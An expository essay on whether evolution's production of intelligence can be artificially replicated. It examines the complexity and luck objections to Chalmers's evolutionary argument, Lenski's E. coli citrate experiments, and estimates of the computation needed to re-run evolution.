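# Can evolution's history be artificially replicated? The complexity and luck objections, simulated evolution as a route to AI, and leak-proof simulations

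## The evolutionary argument and the two objections to it

The evolutionary argument is that human-level artificial intelligence is feasible because natural selection, a process without foresight or understanding, produced human intelligence on Earth. People have both, so they should be able to produce something as intelligent as themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in the 1970s, and the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises in 2010.

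Critics who accept that humans evolved have two main objections to the inference. According to the complexity objection, intelligence needed an evolutionary history too complex for anyone to duplicate artificially. According to the luck objection, intelligence evolved only through extraordinary luck, so repeating the process would probably fail. These objections are distinct because a complex process can reliably produce the same result, while a simple one can depend on chance. A common reply to the complexity objection is that a simulated world could stand in for natural history. This raises the question of whether anyone could make such a simulation leak-proof, so that nothing inside it could reach our world.

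### Natural and artificial evolution

*An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011) follows the biologist Ernst Mayr in describing evolution as a two-step process of random variation and selection. The members of a population differ, partly because of random changes in their genes. Those whose behavior better suits their environment tend to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit the traits that helped. Over many generations, useful traits accumulate without anyone planning them.

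Artificial evolution runs the same loop on a computer. A programmer starts with a population of programs, or of simulated creatures controlled by programs, makes altered copies, keeps the better ones and repeats. Genetic algorithms are the best-known procedures of this kind. The programmer defines "better" with a fitness function, a rule that scores each variant and so determines which ones reproduce.

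*The Genesys System* describes a small example from the days of the Connection Machine, an early parallel supercomputer. Simulated ants had to follow a trail of black squares across a white grid, with turns, gaps and jumps that grew harder further along. The first ants were random programs that could sense their surroundings and move, but had no built-in ability to follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population could follow it nearly perfectly. The fitness function for a task like this can be very simple, such as a count of the trail squares an ant reaches.

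Natural evolution has no such rule. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a paper that advocates growing machine minds in artificial ecologies, stresses that evolution produced the human brain, with its roughly 86 billion neurons, without an objective function or a designer. That is correct, but an objective function has advantages as well as disadvantages. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more offspring, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that extra intelligence often has significant drawbacks for an animal, such as higher energy use or slower maturation, which may outweigh the benefits. An engineer can select directly for intelligence and avoid much of this waste. But the engineer has to write the test and supply the computing power to run it, whereas in nature a whole planet served as the test. Scoring ants on a grid takes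 little computation, but scoring general intelligence may take a lot.

### Early forms of the idea

Turing (1950) made the comparison with evolution near the end of his paper on whether machines can think. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

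Turing hoped the procedure would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it faster. The experimenter also need not wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it. Turing did not claim that machine intelligence must be feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. But his two reasons are still the main ones for thinking that people could produce intelligence faster than evolution did.

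Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh based experiments on this comparison, using finite-state machines, simple devices that read a symbol, put out a symbol and switch between a limited number of internal states. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965) describe the method in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*. A random mutation of one machine produces an "offspring", both machines are tested on the same recorded history, and whichever scores higher against the given goal becomes the next parent. The group held that intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's environment, so a typical task was to guess the next symbol in a sequence. The title of their book of the following year, *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (1966), stated the larger goal, and a later paper by Fogel, Angeline and Fogel also describes the method as originally an alternative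 way of generating artificial intelligence. The experiments showed that variation and selection work on machines, but they gave little indication of how much the method could achieve, because predicting symbols is very far from human-level intelligence.

Moravec (1976) came closest to the modern argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. He argued that evolved intelligence shows machine intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought nature supplied several examples, since octopuses and squid had developed large brains independently of vertebrates. Early aviators had lacked engines with enough power for their weight, and he thought AI researchers lacked computing power, by a factor of about a million.

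Two years later, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) added the general principle that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the biological world. "Conversely", if we find it there, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Both statements make the same claim, so the second does not support the first. Critics of the evolutionary argument reject this very step.

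The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) object on other grounds. They doubt that existing ideas in AI would suffice even with a billion times the processing power of the day. They also reject Moravec's case for neural nets because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". That is surely right, but it doesn't weaken the evolutionary argument. A critic of that argument would need to identify something that evolution could reach and designers cannot.

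The flight comparison gives some reason to distrust the complexity objection in its crudest form. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic who protests that birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals to evolve, so engineers might have to breed flying machines through many generations of crashes. Engineers built aeroplanes without doing this, so a long evolutionary history doesn't prove that people must repeat it. But an aeroplane copies only one thing that birds do, and flying is much easier to define than general intelligence, so the success of aeroplanes is only modest evidence that people can build general intelligence without repeating evolution.

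### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses the evolutionary argument as one part of a larger case. He defines "AI" narrowly, as artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The larger case runs from AI to AI+ and from there to AI++. The evolutionary argument supports only the claim that there will be AI in the first place, and it shares that job with a separate argument from the possibility of emulating a human brain. Slightly paraphrased, it runs:

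- (i) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (ii) If evolution did so, then people can produce AI before long.
- (iii) Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose this as a cautious figure, and his own credence in human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat over one half. Forecasters now tend to expect it within decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models that project computing trends, and a median of 2047 from an expert survey that is already a few years old. The definitions vary, and none matches Chalmers's exactly. If such forecasts come true, his conclusion will be true as well, but that would not show that his reasoning was right, because engineers might build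 human-level AI without drawing on evolution.

In the phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He deliberately does not count everything that might stop AI from arriving, since "there will be AI unless something stops it" would be an almost empty claim. The complexity and luck objections are therefore not defeaters, because both deny that people have the capacity at all. Chalmers concedes in a note that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. If people knew exactly how to re-run evolution but could never afford the computers, one could say that they lacked the capacity, or that they had it but couldn't use it. The more practical versions of the complexity objection are about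 this situation.

Chalmers gives two reasons to believe premise (ii). The first is that human-level intelligence is attainable, since evolution produced it. The second is that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so humans, who have both, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Turing had hoped for the same speedup, and Chalmers uses it as a premise. He claims that the argument makes at least a prima facie case for its conclusion.

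One could resist the argument by denying outright that evolution produced intelligence. More interestingly, one could grant that it did and hold that it used means which people cannot mechanically replicate. Chalmers lists four possibilities. Evolution might have needed:

- help from a superintelligence that intervened;
- other nonmechanical processes along the way;
- an enormously complex history that we could never artificially duplicate;
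- an enormous amount of luck.

The complexity and luck objections require no revision of the scientific picture of life, so a thoroughgoing naturalist can accept either of them. They therefore deserve separate treatment from appeals to superintelligent intervention or nonmechanical processes, which would require a large revision.

Chalmers then suggests replacing "Evolution produced human-level intelligence" in both premises with "Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes premise (ii) easier to accept, because its "if" clause is stronger. But premise (i) now asserts more, and Chalmers accepts that anyone who believes in nonmechanical processes, supernatural intervention or extraordinary luck will reject it.

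Chalmers's rewording moves the dispute over luck from premise (ii) to premise (i) without refuting the objector. Suppose someone wins at roulette ten times in a row, and a friend reasons, "She did it, so I can." The obvious answer is that she was lucky. If the friend instead says, "If she did it without luck, I can do it too," the claim is much more plausible, but the friend now has to show that she did it without luck, and the new wording doesn't help with that. Similarly, Chalmers says that the reworded premise (i) remains plausible, but the luck objection is a reason to doubt that premise.

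Rewording premise (i) does not affect the complexity objection. Chalmers rightly leaves believers in an enormously complex history off his list of people who would deny the new premise, because a history can be mechanical and nonmiraculous at every step and still be impossible for anyone to duplicate, as last year's weather was. A defender of the complexity objection can therefore accept the reworded premise (i) in full and still deny premise (ii).

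### Two versions of the argument

Chalmers leaves open how people would produce AI. He mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning, and doubts only that direct programming will be the route that succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom saw that leaving the route open obscures the difference between two arguments, so they state each one separately. They also set a somewhat more demanding target than Chalmers does, a system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

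The *argument from problem difficulty* treats evolution's success as a clue to how hard the problem is:

- (1′) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2′) If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- (3′) If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine of human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- (4′) If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
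- (5′) Therefore engineers will build such a machine before long.

The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps (1′) and (2′) and then commits itself to a method:

- (3″) Before long, people will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match, within a human timescale, the optimization that natural selection carried out in our ancestry, provided that the process was non-hard.
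- (4″) Therefore genetic algorithms will before long yield results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

Shulman and Bostrom explain the term "non-hard" through two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, workable designs are rare, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it. The luck objection is that we live in something like the second scenario. Our existence alone cannot refute this, because every evolved civilization, however improbable, finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet (an observation selection effect).

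There is a wide range between these extremes, and simple arithmetic shows how unlikely intelligence must be for the luck objection to hold. Suppose one complete re-run of evolution requires resources C and produces human-level intelligence with probability p. If the runs are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/p, and the expected resources required are C/p. If p were one in a thousand, intelligence would count as lucky by ordinary standards, yet a project that could complete a thousand runs would have a fair chance of success, whereas if p were one in 10^1000, no project could succeed by repetition. The luck objection is that p is far too small, and the complexity objection is that C is far too large or, in its strongest form, that nobody could set up the run with any amount of resources. Engineers might also be able to raise p and lower C, since they need not copy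 Earth's conditions or its inefficiencies.

The two objections therefore bear on different premises.

| Premise | Version it belongs to | Luck objection | Complexity objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2′ | Both | Denies it directly | Can accept it |
| 3′ | Problem difficulty | Can accept it | Denies it only if engineers, too, need the history |
| 4′ | Problem difficulty | Can accept it | Can accept it |
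| 3″ | Evolutionary algorithms | Makes it irrelevant, since it covers only non-hard processes | Denies it directly |

If 2′ is false, neither version works. Engineers might still build human-level AI, but evolution's success would no longer be a reason to expect it. If only 3″ is false, because the computation is out of reach or because no one can recreate the conditions, the argument from evolutionary algorithms fails. The argument from problem difficulty can survive, because it has no premise about computing power or re-running evolution. Shulman and Bostrom could not find an estimate that would support 3″, so they fall back on 3′ and 4′, which they think may be easier to support on intuitive grounds.

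Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this retreat makes the argument depend heavily on 3′. Evolution's record may show that a blind search can find intelligence without extraordinary luck, but it does not show that engineers are good at finding what blind searches find. Confidence in engineers has to come from another source, such as the general growth of human problem-solving skill. If that confidence is high enough, the evolutionary argument becomes superfluous, because such engineers could be expected to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. So 3′ is useful only to someone who thinks engineers can solve a moderately difficult problem but not every problem.

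The complexity objection can still reach 3′, but only if the critic also argues that the history was indispensable, so that no designer could obtain human-level intelligence without it or some adequate substitute. The aeroplane shows that an intricate history need not be indispensable. The objection's strength therefore depends on which features of the history an engineer would have to reproduce, and how exactly.

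## What would count as replicating an evolutionary history

Replicating the evolution of intelligence could mean three things. The strictest is duplicating the history, so that the same mutations, droughts and extinctions happen in the same order. A looser version is re-running the process, starting with similar organisms in a similar environment and letting variation and selection work, whatever events occur along the way. The loosest is using any process that produces a comparable intelligence, even if it looks nothing like life on Earth.

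Duplicating evolution's history is plainly impossible, because most of its events left no record. But the evolutionary argument doesn't require duplication, since an intelligent machine doesn't need the ancestors that humans had, such as fish. Critics are right that the history was too complex to duplicate, but to refute the argument they must also show that intelligence requires that history or one equally complex.

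If re-runs of evolution from a similar start usually ended without intelligence, genetic algorithms could match the scale of natural selection and still not match its results. Engineers who took another route might still succeed. This claim about re-runs is close to the luck objection, and distinguishing the two takes some care.

Defenders of the evolutionary argument therefore have good reason to say that another route would do, but the less that route resembles natural history, the less evidence evolution's success provides that it will produce intelligence. Similarly, a good cake is strong evidence that its recipe works, but much weaker evidence for a recipe that leaves out half the ingredients. Evolution's record would fully support an exact duplicate, which nobody can produce, but it gives little reason to expect a wholly different process to work, even though such a process may be easy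 to run.

### Plotnitsky's objection and Chalmers's reply

Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar in cultural studies, raised the complexity objection in one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. As Chalmers summarizes it in his 2012 reply, the brain may be too complex for people to emulate before long, and evolution may require too much complexity for artificial evolution to be possible in the relevant time. This is milder than the possibility Chalmers had listed in 2010, that we could *never* duplicate evolution's history. Since Plotnitsky's objection concerns only how soon this could be done, Chalmers could partly answer it by pointing out that his deadline was centuries away.

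He allowed nearly three centuries for the brain. He expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He added a second century for any remaining details of the structure inside neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

He found evolution harder to deal with, because its hundreds of millions of years involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. He answered that the argument requires only a "relevantly similar" process, not an emulation of the whole history. By "relevantly similar" he means that the process also ends in an intelligent system, and it could get there by a quite different route.

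This answers the demand for duplication, but Chalmers's wording favors his own side. It counts a process as relevantly similar because of its result, and the critic doubts that any process within our reach has that result. Chalmers recognizes that the evolution of intelligence may still depend essentially on a level of complexity that we cannot hope to replicate within centuries. He concedes that he has no knockdown argument that it doesn't, though he would be surprised if it did, and he cites the early accomplishments of artificial evolution in support.

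He then concludes that worries about complexity and observation selection effects raise enough doubt that the evolutionary argument should play a secondary role, with brain emulation in the primary one. His larger case loses little, because he needs only one sound argument for the claim that there will be AI. The choice makes sense, because emulation copies evolution's finished product, the brain, which we can still examine, whereas most of the events that shaped it can no longer be observed.

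However, successfully emulating a brain would not show that the evolutionary argument is right, because the emulation would be a copy of something that evolutionary history had produced. Someone could accept that the copy would be intelligent and still hold that nobody could have arrived at the design without that history.

### Gould's replay of life's tape

To support the complexity objection, a critic needs a reason to think that the details of life's history made a lasting difference to whether intelligence appeared. Complexity alone is not enough. The air in a room has a history of countless molecular collisions, yet anyone can reproduce its temperature and pressure without repeating them.

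In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the distant past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He thought the replay would look very different from the original. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

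Gould's main example was the fate of the strange animals of the early Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, sets out the two explanations Gould considered for why only a few of these lineages survived. The survivors may have been much better adapted, in which case the same ones would survive in every replay. Or many lineages may have been about equally well adapted, so survival was more like a lottery. One survivor was *Pikaia*, an early relative and possible ancestor of the vertebrates. In a replay, *Opabinia* or *Wiwaxia* might have left descendants instead, and there might have been no people.

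A critic can use Gould's picture to make a much better complexity objection. Human intelligence came at the end of a long chain of events, many of which could have gone differently, and each later step depended on what earlier ones had left in place. Re-running the process will therefore probably produce something else. And because nobody knows which events mattered, someone looking for a shortcut cannot tell which parts of the history are safe to leave out.

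This version combines two ideas that Beatty, a philosopher of biology, finds mixed together in Gould's writing. One is *unpredictability*, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, even in identical environments, because mutations arise at random and in no fixed order. The other is *causal dependence*, meaning that different starting points lead to different outcomes, because a lineage's ancestry limits the variations selection can act on. Beatty contrasts causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. Gould denied that evolution works like this. On the combined view, an outcome is contingent if earlier states were necessary for it but did not guarantee it.

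Unpredictability supports the luck objection because it lowers *p*, the chance that any one run succeeds. Causal dependence supports the complexity objection because it gives an engineer more to get right, which raises the cost *C*. Neither makes replication impossible by itself. An engineer can compensate for unpredictability with more runs, as long as *p* is not too small, and for causal dependence by starting from the right earlier state, if that state is known.

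The combination looks much worse, but how much worse depends on whether the experimenter can recognize progress along the way. Suppose intelligence requires ten developments in sequence, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. A complete run succeeds about once in 10^10 attempts. An experimenter who can spot each development when it happens, save a copy of that population and restart from there needs about ten short runs per stage, or 100 in all. These numbers are invented, but saving intermediate stages can greatly reduce the number of attempts, only if the experimenter can recognize a promising stage before the final result appears.

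Beatty's own biological example shows another gap in the critic's case. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis, a trace of that history. Yet both animals swim very well, and an engineer who wanted a swimmer would not care about the pelvis. Gould's doubt about anything like *Homo sapiens* also concerns a particular kind of animal, while the evolutionary argument needs only something with comparable abilities. So the critic has to show that contingency can decide whether a useful ability appears at all, as it did in a long-running experiment on bacteria.

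### Citrate and the twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve genetically identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, his group moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria compete for scarce glucose. Every 500 generations, the group freezes a sample of each population, which researchers can later revive and let evolve again. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

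Gould regretted that nobody could perform his experiment. Twelve initially identical populations evolving side by side are a small version of it, and they have mostly evolved in similar ways. Blount and colleagues report in their 2018 review that all twelve evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness. Many of the same genes changed across populations, though the exact mutations rarely matched.

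The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. Its concentration is about twelve times that of glucose because a 1950 recipe called for a large dose to make penicillin more lethal in an unrelated procedure, and later laboratories kept the recipe. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so each flask held a large food supply that the bacteria could not initially use. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) report in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that one population had evolved the ability to use it by generation 31,500. None of the other eleven had done so by the time of the 2018 review.

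The ability probably either came from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in only one population. The group could use the frozen samples to find out which. Early samples should produce citrate users as readily as late ones if one rare mutation was enough, but less readily if the population's history mattered.

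Blount and colleagues restarted the population from clones taken at 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only from clones of generation 20,000 or later. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor or among 9 × 10^12 cells from 60 early clones. They concluded that at least one "potentiating" mutation, which made citrate use more likely to evolve later, had arisen by generation 20,000.

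Both of Beatty's ideas apply here. The outcome was unpredictable, since twelve identical populations in identical conditions did not all gain the ability. It was also causally dependent on history, since the chance of gaining the ability depended on which ancestor a replay began from. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives a general reason why this dependence can arise. Later changes depend on earlier ones when a mutation helps only in the presence of certain others, but would not if every mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it.

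Later work casts doubt on the natural inference that the first 20,000 generations slowly assembled parts that citrate use required. The first step toward citrate use was a mutation that copied the gene for a citrate transporter and placed the copy next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, built a version of this mutation into bacteria from different points in the population's history and measured whether it helped them compete.

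The mutation gave an advantage of about 2.4 percent in the strain where the ability first evolved. It gave about 1 percent in the original ancestor, though this was close to the smallest difference the test could detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from before the innovation, cutting fitness by more than 20 percent in five of them. Leon and colleagues conclude that an early citrate user would have gained slightly but lost out to rivals with better mutations for using glucose. Those glucose mutations then produced strains in which the first step toward using citrate was harmful. A weak citrate user could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed the harm and competition over glucose had slowed.

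The population therefore spent much of this history, thousands of generations, getting into and then out of a condition in which the useful mutation was harmful. This makes the length of an evolutionary history weaker evidence of how complex its product is. Human intelligence took a very long time to evolve, but some of that time may also have been spent overcoming obstacles that an engineer would never face.

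### How an experimenter can shorten the history

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, selected for citrate use more directly. In some flasks they made citrate the only source of carbon, so that only bacteria able to use it could grow. In others they added a little glucose or glycerol and moved the bacteria to fresh medium once a week instead of every day. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first weak ones appeared in as few as 12 generations, and efficient ones within 100. Lenski's ancestral strain also produced citrate users, in 63 days, although these did not become efficient.

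Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the rarity of the original mutant was an artifact of experimental conditions. In Lenski's flasks, citrate was useful only for a short time each day, between the glucose running out and the next transfer, which diluted any weak citrate users a hundredfold. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, likewise ask whether the delay was due to intermittent selection rather than historical contingency. In their 2018 review, Blount and colleagues answer that the fast results required prolonged, intense and focused selection.

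Both sides can be right, because the replays show that history mattered under Lenski's conditions, and the faster experiments show that it mattered far less under others. Van Hofwegen and colleagues go too far when they write that Lenski's populations "negate" Gould's theory, since the citrate population is a clear case of what Gould described. But their experiments matter more than the replays for the evolutionary argument, because an engineer chooses the conditions. Turing expected an intelligent experimenter to work faster than natural selection, and these experimenters did, getting the trait without duplicating any of the original population's history.

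But two features of the problem made it easy. *E. coli* already had the transporter genes it needed, and the mutations mostly changed when and how strongly the cells used them. The experimenters also had a perfect test, because a bacterium that could not eat citrate could not grow. Evolving general intelligence would have neither advantage, because bacteria do not carry dormant genes for it and nobody knows of an environment in which all and only the intelligent survive.

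Progress can also be hard to recognize before it raises fitness. The 2018 review describes another of Lenski's populations, in which one lineage eventually drove out a rival that had been fitter at the start. Replays from the early clones showed that the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits. An experimenter who kept only the fittest early clones would have discarded the lineage that eventually won. The same mistake could ruin an attempt to evolve intelligence in stages, because the ancestor worth saving might have an unremarkable score.

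### From bacteria to minds

The citrate result is an exception even among bacteria. In another experiment that Blount and colleagues review, researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each clone. They grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but their descendants soon reached similar levels.

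The same review covers 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Closely related populations often evolve in similar ways, especially in overall performance. Differences are more common in individual genes and mutations, and they become more likely the longer the populations have been apart. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety and did no formal statistical analysis, so the review can't be used to estimate how often contingency blocks a useful trait. Replays with digital organisms and cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, provide more evidence on that question.

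Human-level intelligence could resemble either case. If it is mainly a matter of performance that many designs can achieve, the maltose result is the better guide, and the particular history may not matter much. If it depends on a few unusual steps that bring little or no benefit until later ones arrive, the citrate result is a better guide. Experiments on bacteria cannot settle this, because bacteria have no nervous systems and do not go through the long development by which an animal's genes build a brain.

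The figure of one population in twelve also cannot serve as an estimate for anything else, because it rests on a single event. An engineer could overcome odds of one in twelve by running a few dozen flasks, but a laboratory with twelve flasks can discover only contingencies with roughly those odds. If an innovation appeared once in a billion such experiments, all twelve populations would lack it, and nobody would know it was missing.

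## How much computation a re-run of evolution would take

Even if every re-run of evolution ended in intelligence, we would still need enough computing power to run one. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on how much is needed, because its premise 3″ is that computers will soon be fast enough to match what natural selection did in our ancestry. Most people who have estimated the amount work out how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate all the animal brains that existed along the way.

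The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the size of a computation as a total number of operations, and FLOPS measures a computer's speed in operations per second. Confusing the two can make an estimate for a year-long computation wrong by a factor of about thirty million, the number of seconds in a year.

### Counting neurons

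The fitness function usually takes more computation than any other part of artificial evolution. A function that scores intelligence may have to simulate each creature's brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms.

Most of the neurons Shulman and Bostrom count belong to insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under 10^6 neurons, a fruit fly has 10^5, and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom err on the high side by giving every insect a fruit fly's brain, which makes 10^24 neurons. They add a factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, and arrive at 10^25. Humans had less than one ten-millionth of the world's neurons before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

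The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the computer must simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than it happened. The required speed is therefore 10^25 neurons times 10^9 times the computation per second for each neuron. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year gives the total computation. The figures below are rounded.

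| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behavior | 1,200,000 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Model that divides each neuron into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

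Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low, because even the neuron model that needs the least computation requires 10^34 FLOPS. They don't explain the difference. They may have applied the thousandfold reduction for high-level models twice, but this is a guess. Yampolskiy (2018) quotes the range unchanged in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*

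The correction helps their case that even a century of continued hardware progress would not close the gap between these speeds and the fastest supercomputer of the time, the Japanese K computer, which ran at 10^16 FLOPS. They say ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century would make computers 10^15 times faster, which is almost exactly enough to reach 10^31 FLOPS. Reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and reaching 10^44 nearly 190.

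### Cotra's evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) predicts when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It bases the forecast on several biological quantities, or anchors, that might indicate how much computation the training would take. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes the underlying question as how much computation it took to "train" the human brain.

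The evolution anchor, the highest of her answers, is the computation that all animal brains performed between the first neurons and modern humans. Relying on it means assuming that human engineers' designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training a machine would take about as much computation as evolution used.

Cotra multiplies the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the amount of brain computation going on at any one time. She dates those nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt list her other inputs in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship program. The average population is 10^21 animals, and the average animal's brain performs 10^4 FLOPS, about as much as the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. Multiplying the three numbers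 gives 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the corrected bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's range, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because two differences between the estimates nearly cancel. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. If that is typical, Cotra's population has about 3 × 10^23 neurons, compared with Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25, but she allows about 33 FLOPS per neuron, while their least demanding model uses one.

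Both figures also depend on crude models of neurons being good enough. If intelligence depended on details that only the most elaborate models capture, the total would be ten billion times larger. Cotra was skeptical of the evolution anchor and gave it a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast. She estimates that one human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and age 32, and the evolution anchor is 10^17 times that.

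### The distance from present computers

The largest published estimate for an AI training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken the K computer about 1,600 years. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger. If the largest runs grew fivefold every year, they would reach the anchor in log(2 × 10^14) / log 5 years, or a little over 20. Reaching the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would take about 35 years. The starting figure matters little, because starting with a run ten times larger would save less than a year and a half.

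Fivefold yearly growth would be very hard to sustain for 20 years, because it comes from larger budgets and longer runs as well as cheaper hardware. At the rate of improvement that Shulman and Bostrom reported, hardware would become about a thousand times cheaper in that time. Most of the remaining factor, about 2 × 10^11, would have to come from spending. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost about 2 × 10^19 dollars, more than 100,000 times the yearly output of the world economy. With constant budgets and run lengths, the gap would take about 96 years to close. Sustaining fivefold growth for 20 years would therefore require either much faster progress in hardware or a far larger economy.

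*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment of Cotra's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a somewhat lower growth rate. According to its source, a 2025 review by John Crox, the computation used in training runs has been growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the evolution anchor is about 26 years away.

Crox also found that better algorithms had been making training about three times more efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 30 percent. This is the main reason her forecast for human-level AI, centered on the 2050s, now looks too late. Together, the two kinds of progress give 10.7-fold growth a year, which would shorten the wait for the evolution anchor to about 14 years. But these algorithms train neural networks, and simulated evolution might not become more efficient at the same rate.

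The reassessment gives little reason to revise the evolution anchor. Astral Codex Ten puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure of 10^41, but does not present this as a correction. It also concludes that Cotra's results would barely have changed if she had kept only the anchor for a human brain that plans over hours to days. Her successes as a forecaster are therefore not evidence that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, or that anyone needs to use that much computation.

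### Counts of creatures, molecules and sunlight

Other writers have measured evolution's work without counting neurons, but their figures are in different units and are easy to misuse. Livnat and Papadimitriou, whom Yampolskiy quotes, put the number of generations since the dawn of life at about 10^12, and remark that a phone's processor takes more steps than that in an hour. But a generation is a much bigger step than a processor's, because a whole population of organisms had to develop and face its surroundings in each one.

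Eric Baum, in *What Is Thought?* (2004), very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. He was arguing that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force, because there are far more possible genomes than creatures that could have tried them out. Converting his count of trials to FLOP would require multiplying it by the FLOP needed to test one creature, which range from very few for a bacterium to a great many for an ape.

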